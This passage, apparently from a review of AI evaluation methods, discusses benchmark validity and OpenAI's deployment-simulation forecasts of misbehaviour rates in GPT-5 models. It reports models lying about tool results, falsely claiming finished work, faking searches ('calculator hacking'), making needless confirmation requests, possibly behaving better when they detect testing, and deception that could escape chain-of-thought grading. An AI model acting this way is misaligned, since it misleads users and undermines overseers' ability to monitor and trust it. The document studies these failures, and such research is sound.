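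Kalaitzidis's remedy is a four-step audit. The auditor states the claimed capability, identifies the theories that the claim relies on, works out what those theories require of a system, and asks whether the benchmark could distinguish such a system from one that succeeds in some simpler way. He applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Dupoux and colleagues for "autonomous learning", in which a system would keep learning from the world without engineers managing its training. He argues that this claim draws on traditions such as cybernetics, which explains learning as continually correcting errors through feedback from the environment. A test that counts how many attempts a system needs to reach a target score would not show whether any such feedback takes place. In his view, the proposal's design departs from the standard theory of learning, but its tests still rely on that theory.

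This argument comes closest in this section to requiring an account of how the system works, since the benchmark has to detect a particular mechanism. But Kalaitzidis says his criterion concerns identifying the mechanism, not whether the benchmark predicts performance. A developer who wants to know how often a product will fail next month can reasonably care only about prediction. The audit also works less well when theories conflict. He notes that cybernetic, social and ecological theories of learning are partly incompatible, so auditors who start from different ones could reach different requirements. He regards such disagreement as informative, but it would not help a developer choose a benchmark.

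Kalaitzidis writes that his framework should be rejected if standard benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as benchmarks derived from his audit. This is a fair test, and the kind Friedman and Breiman would have chosen. His demonstration is an audit of one proposal, which cannot show whether the derived benchmarks would predict better.

### Judging answers when no outcome can be observed

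Nobody can count correct forecasts when there is no outcome to compare them with. If a household asks a chatbot whether cleaner rivers are worth an extra $300 a year in tax, no later event will show that the advice was right. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) turn to a branch of economics that has dealt with this problem for decades. Economists use surveys to estimate the value of things that nobody buys in a market, such as clean water. They have no price to check the answers against, so they test, among other things, whether the answers change as economic theory predicts.

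Alexander and Kling took a published survey about water quality in three American river basins and gave it to six language models. Each model had to advise a four-person household on whether to vote for a clean-up policy. The nine policies combined three levels of improvement with three regions. The researchers presented each policy at ten levels of annual tax between $20 and $3,000 and for three household incomes, and asked every question ten times, for a total of 16,200 votes. Casting the models as advisers made the tests stricter, because an adviser who recommends paying less for a policy that delivers more has made a mistake, while a person who would pay less for it may simply be confused.

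The most basic prediction is that demand falls as the price rises. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 trials of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Yes votes from two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, fell as theory predicts, to 0% and 8% at the highest tax. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the price of cleaning up a distant area but voted to clean up their own area almost regardless of cost.

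Theory also predicts that an improvement is worth at least as much as any smaller improvement it includes. The models nearly always matched this prediction when the policies differed in how clean the water would become. When the policies differed in area, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued a whole region less than the local area inside it in five of eight comparisons. In one of these, Sonnet 4.5's votes implied a value of $919 a year for the region and $1,620 for the local area. The two newest models passed every comparison of this kind that the researchers could score. Finally, richer households should be willing to pay at least as much as poorer ones, and no model violated this in 69 comparisons. Many of these comparisons were easy to pass, though, because the survey could not record values above $3,000.

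Alexander and Kling also checked whether different ways of asking gave similar answers. When they asked Haiku to name the highest acceptable tax, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650, although it had voted yes to $3,000 every time in the referendum at a lower income. Letting Haiku reason first made its answers 2.8 times as large. The two newest models were more coherent, but their valuations of clean water were about four and six times the average among the original survey's human respondents. Their valuations also rose at least in proportion to income, whereas people's usually rise much more slowly.

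These tests can reveal mistakes, but passing them does not show that an answer is right. If an adviser multiplied every sensible valuation by six, demand would still fall with price, larger improvements would still be worth more, and richer households would still pay more. As Alexander and Kling acknowledge, a model could also pass by following a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it for distant rivers. The failures are also uncertain evidence, because the prompt always listed "No" before "Yes", which might explain some of the votes that ignored the price. The researchers had not yet tried the reverse order.

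The theory used here concerns what makes advice about spending good, not how language models produce their answers. It therefore belongs with definitions of the construct, and here the definition is indispensable because no outcome could replace it. The method will be harder to use where experts have no agreed expectations. Economists broadly agree that demand should fall as price rises, but there is no comparable rule for how a chatbot's frankness should vary with the seriousness of bad news.

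### The reply from social simulation

Social scientists have long built simulations without a settled theory. In an example described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Schelling placed squares of two colours on a chessboard and gave each a preference about the colours of its neighbours. Even mild preferences for similar neighbours led to almost complete segregation. No accepted law of human behaviour implied the preferences he chose, and other social scientists could defend different ones.

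Arnold (2018), in *Validation of Computer Simulations from a Kuhnian Perspective*, uses this field to argue that validation is always empirical, whatever theory a simulation contains. A simulation works out the consequences of its assumptions, so its output cannot confirm a theory that is among them. A simulation therefore has the same standing as a theory and must be tested against observations in the same way.

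Arnold considers rival theories normal in the social sciences and thinks these sciences can still explain some things convincingly. He sees the lack of agreed standards for validation as a more serious weakness. In a survey he cites by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo, 65% of articles that used simulated individuals described models that had not been properly validated. Some unvalidated models became examples for others to copy. Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other, inspired a large literature on how cooperation evolves. Arnold says that the tournaments had proved a complete empirical failure by the mid-1990s, but researchers were still citing them as a model for new work in 2010.

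Simulations used to advise on actual policies are validated more thoroughly. The developers of an Australian population model fitted it to survey data, compared its projections with those of other models, tested each component separately, and checked that both the totals and the life stories of individual simulated people were plausible. They could not check its forecast for a pension reform that might never happen. Arnold suggests that such a model is good enough if people make better-grounded decisions with it than without it.

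Like social simulation, AI evaluation has rival theories and few agreed standards, so this reply suggests that developers should work on the standards first. It is a strong answer to the claim that nothing can be validated until a theory of language models is settled. It is weaker against Jo and Wilson, because a comparison with observations still requires deciding what to count.

Arnold's distinction between experiments and simulations also weakens the case for requiring a theory of the system first. He says that scientists work on a real specimen of what they want to study in an experiment, but on a description of it in a computer simulation. Deployment simulation is partly an experiment in this sense, because a developer can run the candidate system itself. Shock-wave modellers need equations because they have no gas inside the computer.

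### Finding the cause when a forecast fails

An account of the system also helps explain errors. When a prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it was false, a point philosophers associate with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Arnold thinks this causes little trouble in established sciences, because some assumptions have much better records than others. If a simulation of a chemical reaction goes wrong, chemists first look for a bug in their program, then question their approximations, and doubt quantum mechanics only as a last resort. He concedes that this ordering can fail when researchers disagree about the fundamentals.

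Developers of AI systems are often in that position. Suppose a company predicts 200 deceptive replies per 100,000 and finds 600 after release. The program that grades the replies may have misgraded those written in the new model's style, users may have given the model longer tasks, or the model may have behaved better in the simulation because it detected that it was being tested. The company can check the first possibility by having people grade a sample of replies, and the second by running the model on short and long versions of the same tasks. Neither check requires a theory of the model. If longer tasks are responsible, the company can improve its next forecast by including more of them in the simulation.

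The company still won't know why length matters. The model might lose track of which searches it has run, or its training might have rewarded reports of finished work. A larger memory in the next release could fix the first problem but not the second, so the company cannot tell from the experiment alone whether its correction will still be needed. Interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, aims to answer such questions.

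## The view that only fitness for a stated use can be judged

Supporters of track records and supporters of theory disagree about how to validate a predictor, but they usually agree that it can be done. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that computer models of the natural world cannot be validated. At the time, US agencies were using such models to assess, for example, whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada could safely hold nuclear waste. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues replied that nobody can establish this, and that observations can only confirm a model in part.

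### Why a match with observations proves little

One of their reasons is that natural systems are open, so circumstances that nobody has listed can change the outcome. They give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person is not at home because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete. A model of groundwater is incomplete in the same way, and modellers also have to guess many of its inputs. They need to know how easily water flows through each block of rock, but a block may be kilometres wide and their samples are much smaller. Drilling enough holes to measure the flow everywhere might change the flow.

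To get a prediction, modellers must add auxiliary assumptions, for example that the minerals in a rock have reached chemical equilibrium with the water. These assumptions make a failed prediction hard to diagnose, as described above. A successful prediction is even harder to interpret, because different models can produce the same output and errors in two assumptions can cancel out.

Oreskes and colleagues also accused modellers of passing off tuning as testing. Some hydrologists divided their data in two, tuned a model on one part and compared its output with the other, much like a test on held-out data. But the model typically failed the comparison, so they adjusted it until it fitted the second part as well, and then had no unused data left. Oreskes and colleagues called the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared supposedly validated models'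 forecasts with what had happened. None of the models had forecast accurately. Several modellers had tuned their models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

They had no doubt that similar limits apply to many models in economics and artificial intelligence. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 avoided disguised tuning, but if Williams and colleagues adjust their method to correct the forecast's errors, they will need to test the new version on another release.

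The logical part of this argument sets a standard that nothing in science can meet. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can prove any scientific hypothesis true. Astronomers therefore haven't proved their theory of eclipses, yet people sensibly rely on it. The five failed models are a better reason for doubt, but they don't show that all forecasts are useless, and someone making a decision still needs to know whether a particular forecast is good enough for it.

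### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, offers a way to answer that question. She agrees that past success guarantees nothing, but she also thinks it is a mistake to try to confirm a model, even in part. Modellers usually know from the outset that their model is false, because they simplify it on purpose. Anyone who thinks that a good match has confirmed it may then trust other results that the simplifications have spoiled. Parker would instead test the claim that the model is adequate for a stated purpose, and she gives two definitions of adequacy:

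- A predictor is adequate in a single instance if using it in that instance achieves the purpose.
- A predictor is adequate in a type of use if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose.

If OpenAI's purpose was to come within 10% of the observed rate, its forecast for GPT-5.4 was adequate in that instance, even if it succeeded by luck. But before a release, a company can't yet see the outcome, so it needs evidence that its forecasts are reliable for that type of use. How likely success must be depends on what is at stake. Parker thinks a predictor that succeeds across a wide range of uses is unlikely to do so by luck and probably has properties that help it succeed. An evaluator could observe the success without knowing what those properties are.

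Her main example is a model of storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause. To be adequate, it has to suit a target, a user, a method, the circumstances and a goal, all at once. The table applies these five elements to her example and to a deployment simulation. (Official guidance on computer models has a related idea, the "context of use".)

| Element | Storm-surge model | Deployment simulation |
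|---|---|---|
| Target | Sea level at particular places on the US coast | The candidate's replies after release |
| User | Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center | The developer's safety team |
| Method | The forecasters' usual procedure | Replaying last month's conversations and grading the replies with an AI model |
| Circumstances | Working computers and a climate like today's | The same tools and a similar mix of users and tasks |
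| Goal | Predict whether the water will exceed hazardous levels within 48 hours | Estimate the rate of deception to within a factor of two |

A poor fit with any of these can make a predictor inadequate. In one of Parker's examples, a simplification in a model magnifies errors in its starting data, so the model fails with one method of estimating those data but might succeed with a better one. In another, the equations are very accurate but too complicated for people who want to use them to understand why something happens.

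Parker's real-world case is a model of the Rhine delta. Haasnoot and colleagues wanted to compare water policies up to the end of this century, so they needed a model fast enough to try many policies within a five-year planning programme. They could not test its long-term forecasts directly, because at most one of their climate scenarios will come true. Instead, they checked whether the model was right about past years, such as whether lakes had been above the level at which damage begins. They also asked whether experts found its response to changes in the dikes plausible. Parker points out that they did not explain why passing these checks was enough.

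### When past success does not carry over

If any of the five elements changes, past success may become irrelevant. Scientists who want to predict how radioactive material would spread from a local reactor may test their model on other materials in other places, rather than wait for a leak. If those places were flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results are only weak evidence that the model will work near the reactor.

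A change of goal alone can make an adequate simulation inadequate. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies come in short conversations and half in long ones. A simulation predicts 100 deceptive replies per 100,000 in short conversations and 300 in long ones, but the true rate is 200 in both. The overall forecast of 200 is right because the errors cancel. Parker would accept that the simulation is adequate for predicting the overall rate. It is inadequate for deciding whether long conversations need extra safeguards, since it makes them look three times as risky as short ones when the risk is the same. If long conversations grow to 80% of replies, the overall forecast will also be wrong, rising to 260 while the true rate stays at 200.

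Parker considers the objection that scientists sometimes want only an accurate description, and answers that an accurate description can be the purpose. Another objection is that her view finds fault with a good model when the problem is a bad method or an unskilled user. She replies that the model is inadequate only when combined with that method or user, and that the best remedy may be to change the method. She also denies that she undervalues accuracy. She accepts that accurate models are often the most useful, but argues that a model that is too slow or too hard to use can also stop scientists from achieving their goals.

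The most serious objection is that evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a predictor is adequate. Joel Katzav raised this problem for climate models and proposed asking only whether their results are real possibilities. These are, roughly, outcomes that scientists have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is also a purpose. She advises evaluators who cannot establish adequacy for one purpose to consider an easier one that still interests them.

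Oreskes and colleagues had already criticised this kind of move. C. F. Tsang had suggested that groundwater modellers who could not meet a performance criterion relax it to one still acceptable for the problem, and Oreskes and colleagues asked who decides what is acceptable. The same question arises for AI developers, because a company that aimed to come within a factor of two and missed by a factor of three could say afterwards that it had only wanted the right order of magnitude. Nothing in Parker's definitions prevents this, but the company can do so by publishing its goal before it sees the results. People who would suffer from a bad forecast have a good claim to help set that goal.

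### From a test score to a conclusion

Educational testers had already developed a similar approach. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the professional standards for tests gave more guidance on how to collect evidence than on which evidence a particular test needed. He proposed first writing out the reasoning that leads from a test score to a conclusion or decision, which he called the interpretive argument. Evaluators then build a validity argument, which presents the evidence for that reasoning and concentrates on its most doubtful assumptions.

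Suppose a college uses an algebra test to decide which students may start calculus and which must first take a remedial course. It assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebraic skills, and that the pass mark separates students who are ready from those who aren't. It also assumes that the remedial course works. If students learn nothing in that course, the college can't justify using the test to send them there, however well the test measures algebra.

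*Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) reports that the main American standards now define validity by how well evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same idea to AI benchmarks. An evaluator states the intended conclusion, lists conditions under which it would follow from the score, gathers evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

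They separate steps that people often treat as one. Generalising from a sample of test cases to others like them requires the sampling conditions described earlier. Extrapolating to other datasets also requires the results to hold on those datasets. A conclusion about a whole task, such as recognising images, also requires a benchmark and a scoring rule that capture the task. ImageNet's rule gave a model five guesses at each picture's label. A model that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" got full marks for a picture labelled as a miniature schnauzer. A model that named three similar breeds, a mailbox and a street sign got no marks, even if the dog was sitting in a street. Such scores may generalise well to new pictures of the same kind but poorly measure how well the model recognises what it is shown.

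Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, compares these steps to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one can undermine the conclusion however strong the others are. An argument with fewer steps has fewer places to fail. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka give up claims about error rates in image recognition generally and make the more modest claim that the benchmark ranks models reliably.

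### One score and three claims

Suppose two chatbots take the earlier test of honesty about tools, in which a search fails on each of 500 prompts. Chatbot A admits the failure in 470 replies (94%) and chatbot B in 440 (88%). In the other replies, they report results they never found. A developer might use these scores to support any of three claims.

| Claim | What it assumes | Evidence that would support it |
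|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | The gap is not due to chance, the grader treats both chatbots alike, and the order stays the same in other conditions that matter | A statistical test of the gap, hand-checked grades for both chatbots, and results with other wordings and tools |
| A will deceive users in a certain share of replies | The prompts resemble failed searches in real use, and the developer knows how often searches will fail | Usage records, graded samples of real conversations, and earlier forecasts checked after release |
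| A is honest | Admitting a failed search is a sign of honesty, and the same honesty shows in other situations | A definition of honesty, agreement with other tests of it, and experiments that rule out other explanations |

The comparison needs the least support. If the prompts are a random sample and the replies are independent, the gap of six percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Even a grader that missed half of each chatbot's false reports would still put A ahead. Rankings can also stay the same when the test changes greatly, as they have for image models, but they are less dependable when scores are close. Freiesleben and Zezulka analyse the contest to predict teenagers' lives, in which the best model for school grades changed more than half the time when researchers redrew the test sample from the same data.

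The claim also depends on what "better" means. If it means "deceives fewer users", the developer needs to know how often each chatbot's searches fail. Suppose A searches more often than B, so that 2,000 of every 100,000 replies from A follow a failed search, compared with 500 from B. A would conceal 6% of its failures, or 120, and B would conceal 12%, or 60. B's users would receive half as many false reports, although A has the better score.

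A forecast of A's rate also depends on the number of failed searches, which is missing. If 500 searches fail per 100,000 replies, the forecast is 30 false reports, and if 2,000 fail, it is 120. The sample of 500 prompts is also consistent with A concealing anywhere from about 4% to 8% of failures, which widens the forecast to between about 20 and 160. Usage records would narrow this range considerably, while a larger test would reduce only the sampling uncertainty. The forecast would still leave out other kinds of deception, such as misquoting a page that A found.

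To claim that A is honest, the developer has to define honesty, so Jo and Wilson's demand for a theory of capability applies. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory that defines the hidden property and relates it to other properties, and test data that represent the behaviour the theory links to the hidden property. The developer can derive further tests from this definition. An honest chatbot should report results accurately when a search succeeds, so a chatbot that apologises for everything would fail. An honest chatbot should also admit failures just as often when the user badly wants an answer or could not easily discover the truth. Alexander and Kling add that evaluators of language models need to check stability across versions, so the developer would have to repeat these tests after an update.

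These tests rely on a definition of honesty and don't require an account of how the chatbot works. Some psychologists, such as Denny Borsboom, hold that a valid test also needs a causal link between the property and the scores, so the developer would have to show that honesty causes A to admit its failures. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard this as an account of what validity is, and Kane's approach as an account of how people can find out about it. If Borsboom is right, calling a chatbot honest nearly requires a theory of the system, while the comparison and the forecast do not.

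Few benchmarks have the support that the third claim needs. For this reason, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, includes a checklist for designing and interpreting them. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack construct validity. This conclusion is too strong for a benchmark that people use only to compare systems or to forecast an outcome they can check.

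Choosing which chatbot to release requires more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, ask whether a rule for making decisions reflects the benefits and drawbacks, treats groups of people fairly and avoids harmful wider effects. For example, chatbot A might admit failures in English but conceal them in Welsh, and its average score would not show the harm to Welsh speakers.

### Which uses count as the same type

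Parker's approach may not let developers avoid the argument about theory. They need only show that a predictor succeeds in a type of use, but they still have to decide which uses belong to that type. Parker describes the usual circumstances of a storm-surge forecast as ones without power cuts, in a climate like today's, "etc." Meteorologists can fill in the "etc." because they know which circumstances affect a surge, such as the wind and the shape of the coast. Developers know much less about which circumstances affect a chatbot's behaviour.

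Suppose a company has forecast the rate of deception for 20 releases, and 18 of the forecasts were within a factor of two. All 16 forecasts for minor updates succeeded, but only two of the four for newly trained models did. If the next release is a newly trained model, the company could cite a success rate of 90% for all its releases or 50% for new models. It could also consider only new models with the same tools, which might leave one case. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which type of case to use the reference class problem. Narrowing the type can exclude cases that differ in important ways, but may leave too few to learn from.

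The company can use its record to help choose. If the kind of release made no difference, both failures would fall among the four new models only about 3% of the time, so new training probably matters. It could examine the effect of task length or language in the same way. But it cannot examine every difference, and its record contains no evidence about a difference that has never occurred, such as a tool that no earlier model could use. In those cases it needs some other reason to think the old forecasts are relevant.

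So on this view, much of the question about theory becomes a question about which circumstances to choose. This is still progress, because a company can find out whether new training makes its forecasts less accurate without knowing why chatbots deceive people. Freiesleben and Zezulka also conclude that drawing conclusions from benchmarks still requires theory, but they count the conditions that connect a score to a conclusion as part of "theory". As Cox argued, an account of the system matters most in unfamiliar circumstances. The goal itself can also require one, since Parker allows a goal to include making correct predictions for roughly the right reasons.

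People who agree on the type of use may still disagree about how much evidence is enough. Kane rejected the idea that every use of a test requires every kind of evidence, but *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on*, an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, notes that the amount required is still unclear after a century of work on validity. Parker recommends a more careful assessment where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences. A developer following that advice might accept 20 past forecasts when planning how many staff should review complaints, but require far more before removing a safeguard against a grave failure.

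## Whether a forecast of the next release holds up after launch

A company can cite its past forecasts only if somebody wrote them down and checked them. Williams and colleagues did this for several releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Their study directly tested forecasting without a theory of the system.

### The procedure

Deployment simulation has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes everything after it.
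2. The candidate writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each kind, and records the share of replies that the grader flags. That share is the forecast.
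5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

For example, if a user asked last month's model for a museum's opening hours, the candidate receives the same request. If it makes up a search result, the grader counts one case of lying about tools. The simulation ends with that reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

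Fixing the graders in advance keeps the comparison fair. A developer who could rewrite the graders' instructions after release could make a poor forecast look right, for instance by no longer counting small exaggerations as deception.

### The design of the study

The researchers studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

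The study covered four releases but had only three sets of forecasts, because it included no predecessor to GPT-5. Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

Before they looked at GPT-5.4's behaviour in real use, they recorded three hypotheses in a public archive:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed as it was for GPT-5.2. This was the primary hypothesis.
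- The forecasts would be more accurate than estimates from "challenging prompts", the difficult prompts behind the straight-line forecasts described earlier. These estimates existed for nine categories of prohibited content.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur after release in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

They tested the first two hypotheses with the likelihood score, averaged over the categories. If two methods were equally good, the difference between their losses in any category would be as likely to favour one as the other. With nine categories, there are 512 ways to choose which method each difference favours. The p-value is the share of these that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the actual result, so a small value is evidence that the simulation is better.

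### What happened to the three hypotheses

The primary hypothesis failed. The simulation had a lower loss than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

The simulation narrowly beat the challenging prompts. It had the lower loss in six of nine categories, and 24 of the 512 possible arrangements were at least as favourable (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result should not be called confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the rival estimates after seeing the outcomes.

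The challenging prompts were also a weak baseline for judging the simulation. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the fitted line predicted that it would help with such crime in 0.7 of every 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the one from the challenging prompts, by almost as much as the simulation's forecast was.

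The third hypothesis held, since an audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour at the threshold rate would have appeared about 20 times in the sample, and the researchers assumed their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. But an audit that was bad at noticing new behaviour would have given the same result. The evidence that the audit can notice new behaviour comes from "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release. This evidence covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the check.

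### The favourable results

Other comparisons favour the simulation. Across the three sets of forecasts, it correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 84% of the cases where the behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories that the challenging prompts also covered, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 such cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties, because no model had failed any of the prompts about extremism. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the prompts in seven. If small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

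The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates also supports the method. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5.

### How both sets of results can be true

The simulation's correlation and median error look less impressive when compared with those of a forecast that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

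Copying the old figures worked well because many rates barely changed. Nine of the 20 changed by a factor of less than 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation had the smaller multiplicative error for only three of these. It had the smaller error for eight of the other 11. This is a real advantage, but the researchers could identify those 11 behaviours only after release. Selecting behaviours whose rates changed a lot also guarantees that a forecast of no change is wrong for all of them.

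Before release, a developer has only the forecast, and must decide whether to believe it when it differs sharply from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecast and the old rate differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Closer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
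| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | Forecast |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | Forecast |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Forecast |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | No change |
| False claims of real-world experience | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

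The forecast and the old rate were each closer in four of the eight cases. That is too few cases to show which is more accurate, but they give a developer little reason to trust a forecast of a large change more than the old rate.

The forecast was worst for calculator hacking. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, which would have meant the problem almost disappeared, but the problem became more than three times as common, at 35.2 per 100,000. The sample contained roughly 250 cases, too many for chance to explain the error. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

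Because common behaviours dominate the likelihood score, a few categories determined the overall result. Compared with predicting "no change", the simulation's loss per 100,000 replies was 99.6 higher on fabricated facts and 57.0 higher on calculator hacking, but 97.4 lower on lying about tools. The other 17 categories nearly cancelled out, so the simulation's total loss was 64.6 higher. Without fabricated facts, its total would have been lower than that of "no change".

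In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next model, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations leads graders to wrongly flag some replies as containing fabricated facts. It is unclear whether this affected the forecast for GPT-5.4.

Whether a rate will rise or fall is easier to predict than the rate itself. Williams and colleagues predicted the direction by comparing simulated rates for the new and old models, so an error that affected both could cancel out. For hateful content, the simulated rates were both too low but correctly showed an increase. They rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

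This suggests correcting the forecast by multiplying the old model's real rate by the change seen in simulation. For hateful content, that would have given a forecast of about 31 instead of 25, closer to the real 39. But among the nine categories with the necessary published figures, the correction would have improved the forecast in four and worsened it in four, and it would still need testing on another release.

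### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues filed two sets of forecasts for GPT-5.4. They date the first to 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release, although their measurement window implies a 5 March release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for about six weeks. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines. They give the results for each stage.

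| Stage | Lower loss than "no change" | p | Lower loss than challenging prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| Filed on 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Only the first row shows what OpenAI could have known at launch, and those forecasts did not clearly beat either baseline. If the team's account is accurate, the second set was still blind, but it tests a method that OpenAI had not finished when it released the model.

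Both corrections made the simulation look worse, and the researchers deserve credit for reporting them. One changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 per 100,000 to 267.7. The wrong figure had made a forecast of "no change" look much less accurate than it was, and correcting it accounts for the whole move from 0.20 to 0.66.

The later forecasts were less accurate in at least one category, harassment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published at launch, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because other safeguards would catch some violations. The revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 63.4.

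### Other limits on the evidence

An AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did all the grading, both in the simulation and after release. For the categories of deception, it also read the new model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes a reply. It counted a fabricated fact as deception only when that reasoning indicated that the new model did not believe what it told the user. If a future model reveals less in its reasoning, the predicted and observed rates could both fall while the deception continues.

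The quality of grading also depends on which model does it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from a separate OpenAI project, compared AI judges with human experts and found that more capable judges agreed better with the experts about how serious a problem was. This is encouraging for using newer models as graders, but it doesn't show how accurate the graders in this study were.

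The sample left out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. It included only ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the coding agent Codex, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts might be better or worse for these uses, but the results don't show which.

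For a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to its live products may have caused some of the weekly variation. A forecast for two weeks in March could therefore be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the new model.

The blind test also covered only one release. One fault in the simulation could spoil several forecasts at once, so the 20 categories are not independent trials.

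OpenAI tested its own method on data that outsiders cannot obtain. No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026, and there has been little public criticism. When Williams and colleagues described the work on an online forum, a commenter asked when models mention being tested, but nobody there challenged the forecasts. In its announcement, OpenAI compares the simulation with a baseline of unchanged rates, but only for behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It does not mention that the primary hypothesis failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report on the study, repeats the 92% and 54% figures and also omits the failure.

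More blind tests are possible, because OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would potentially violate its harassment policy. It called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the method also produced many of OpenAI's findings about misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI published the observed rates for these models, readers could see whether the forecasts are improving.

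### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to the OpenAI models of that time if they agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

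Forecasts made by replaying WildChat conversations had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would behave better in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is a modest success, but the WildChat conversations were about two years old and came from people using much weaker models.

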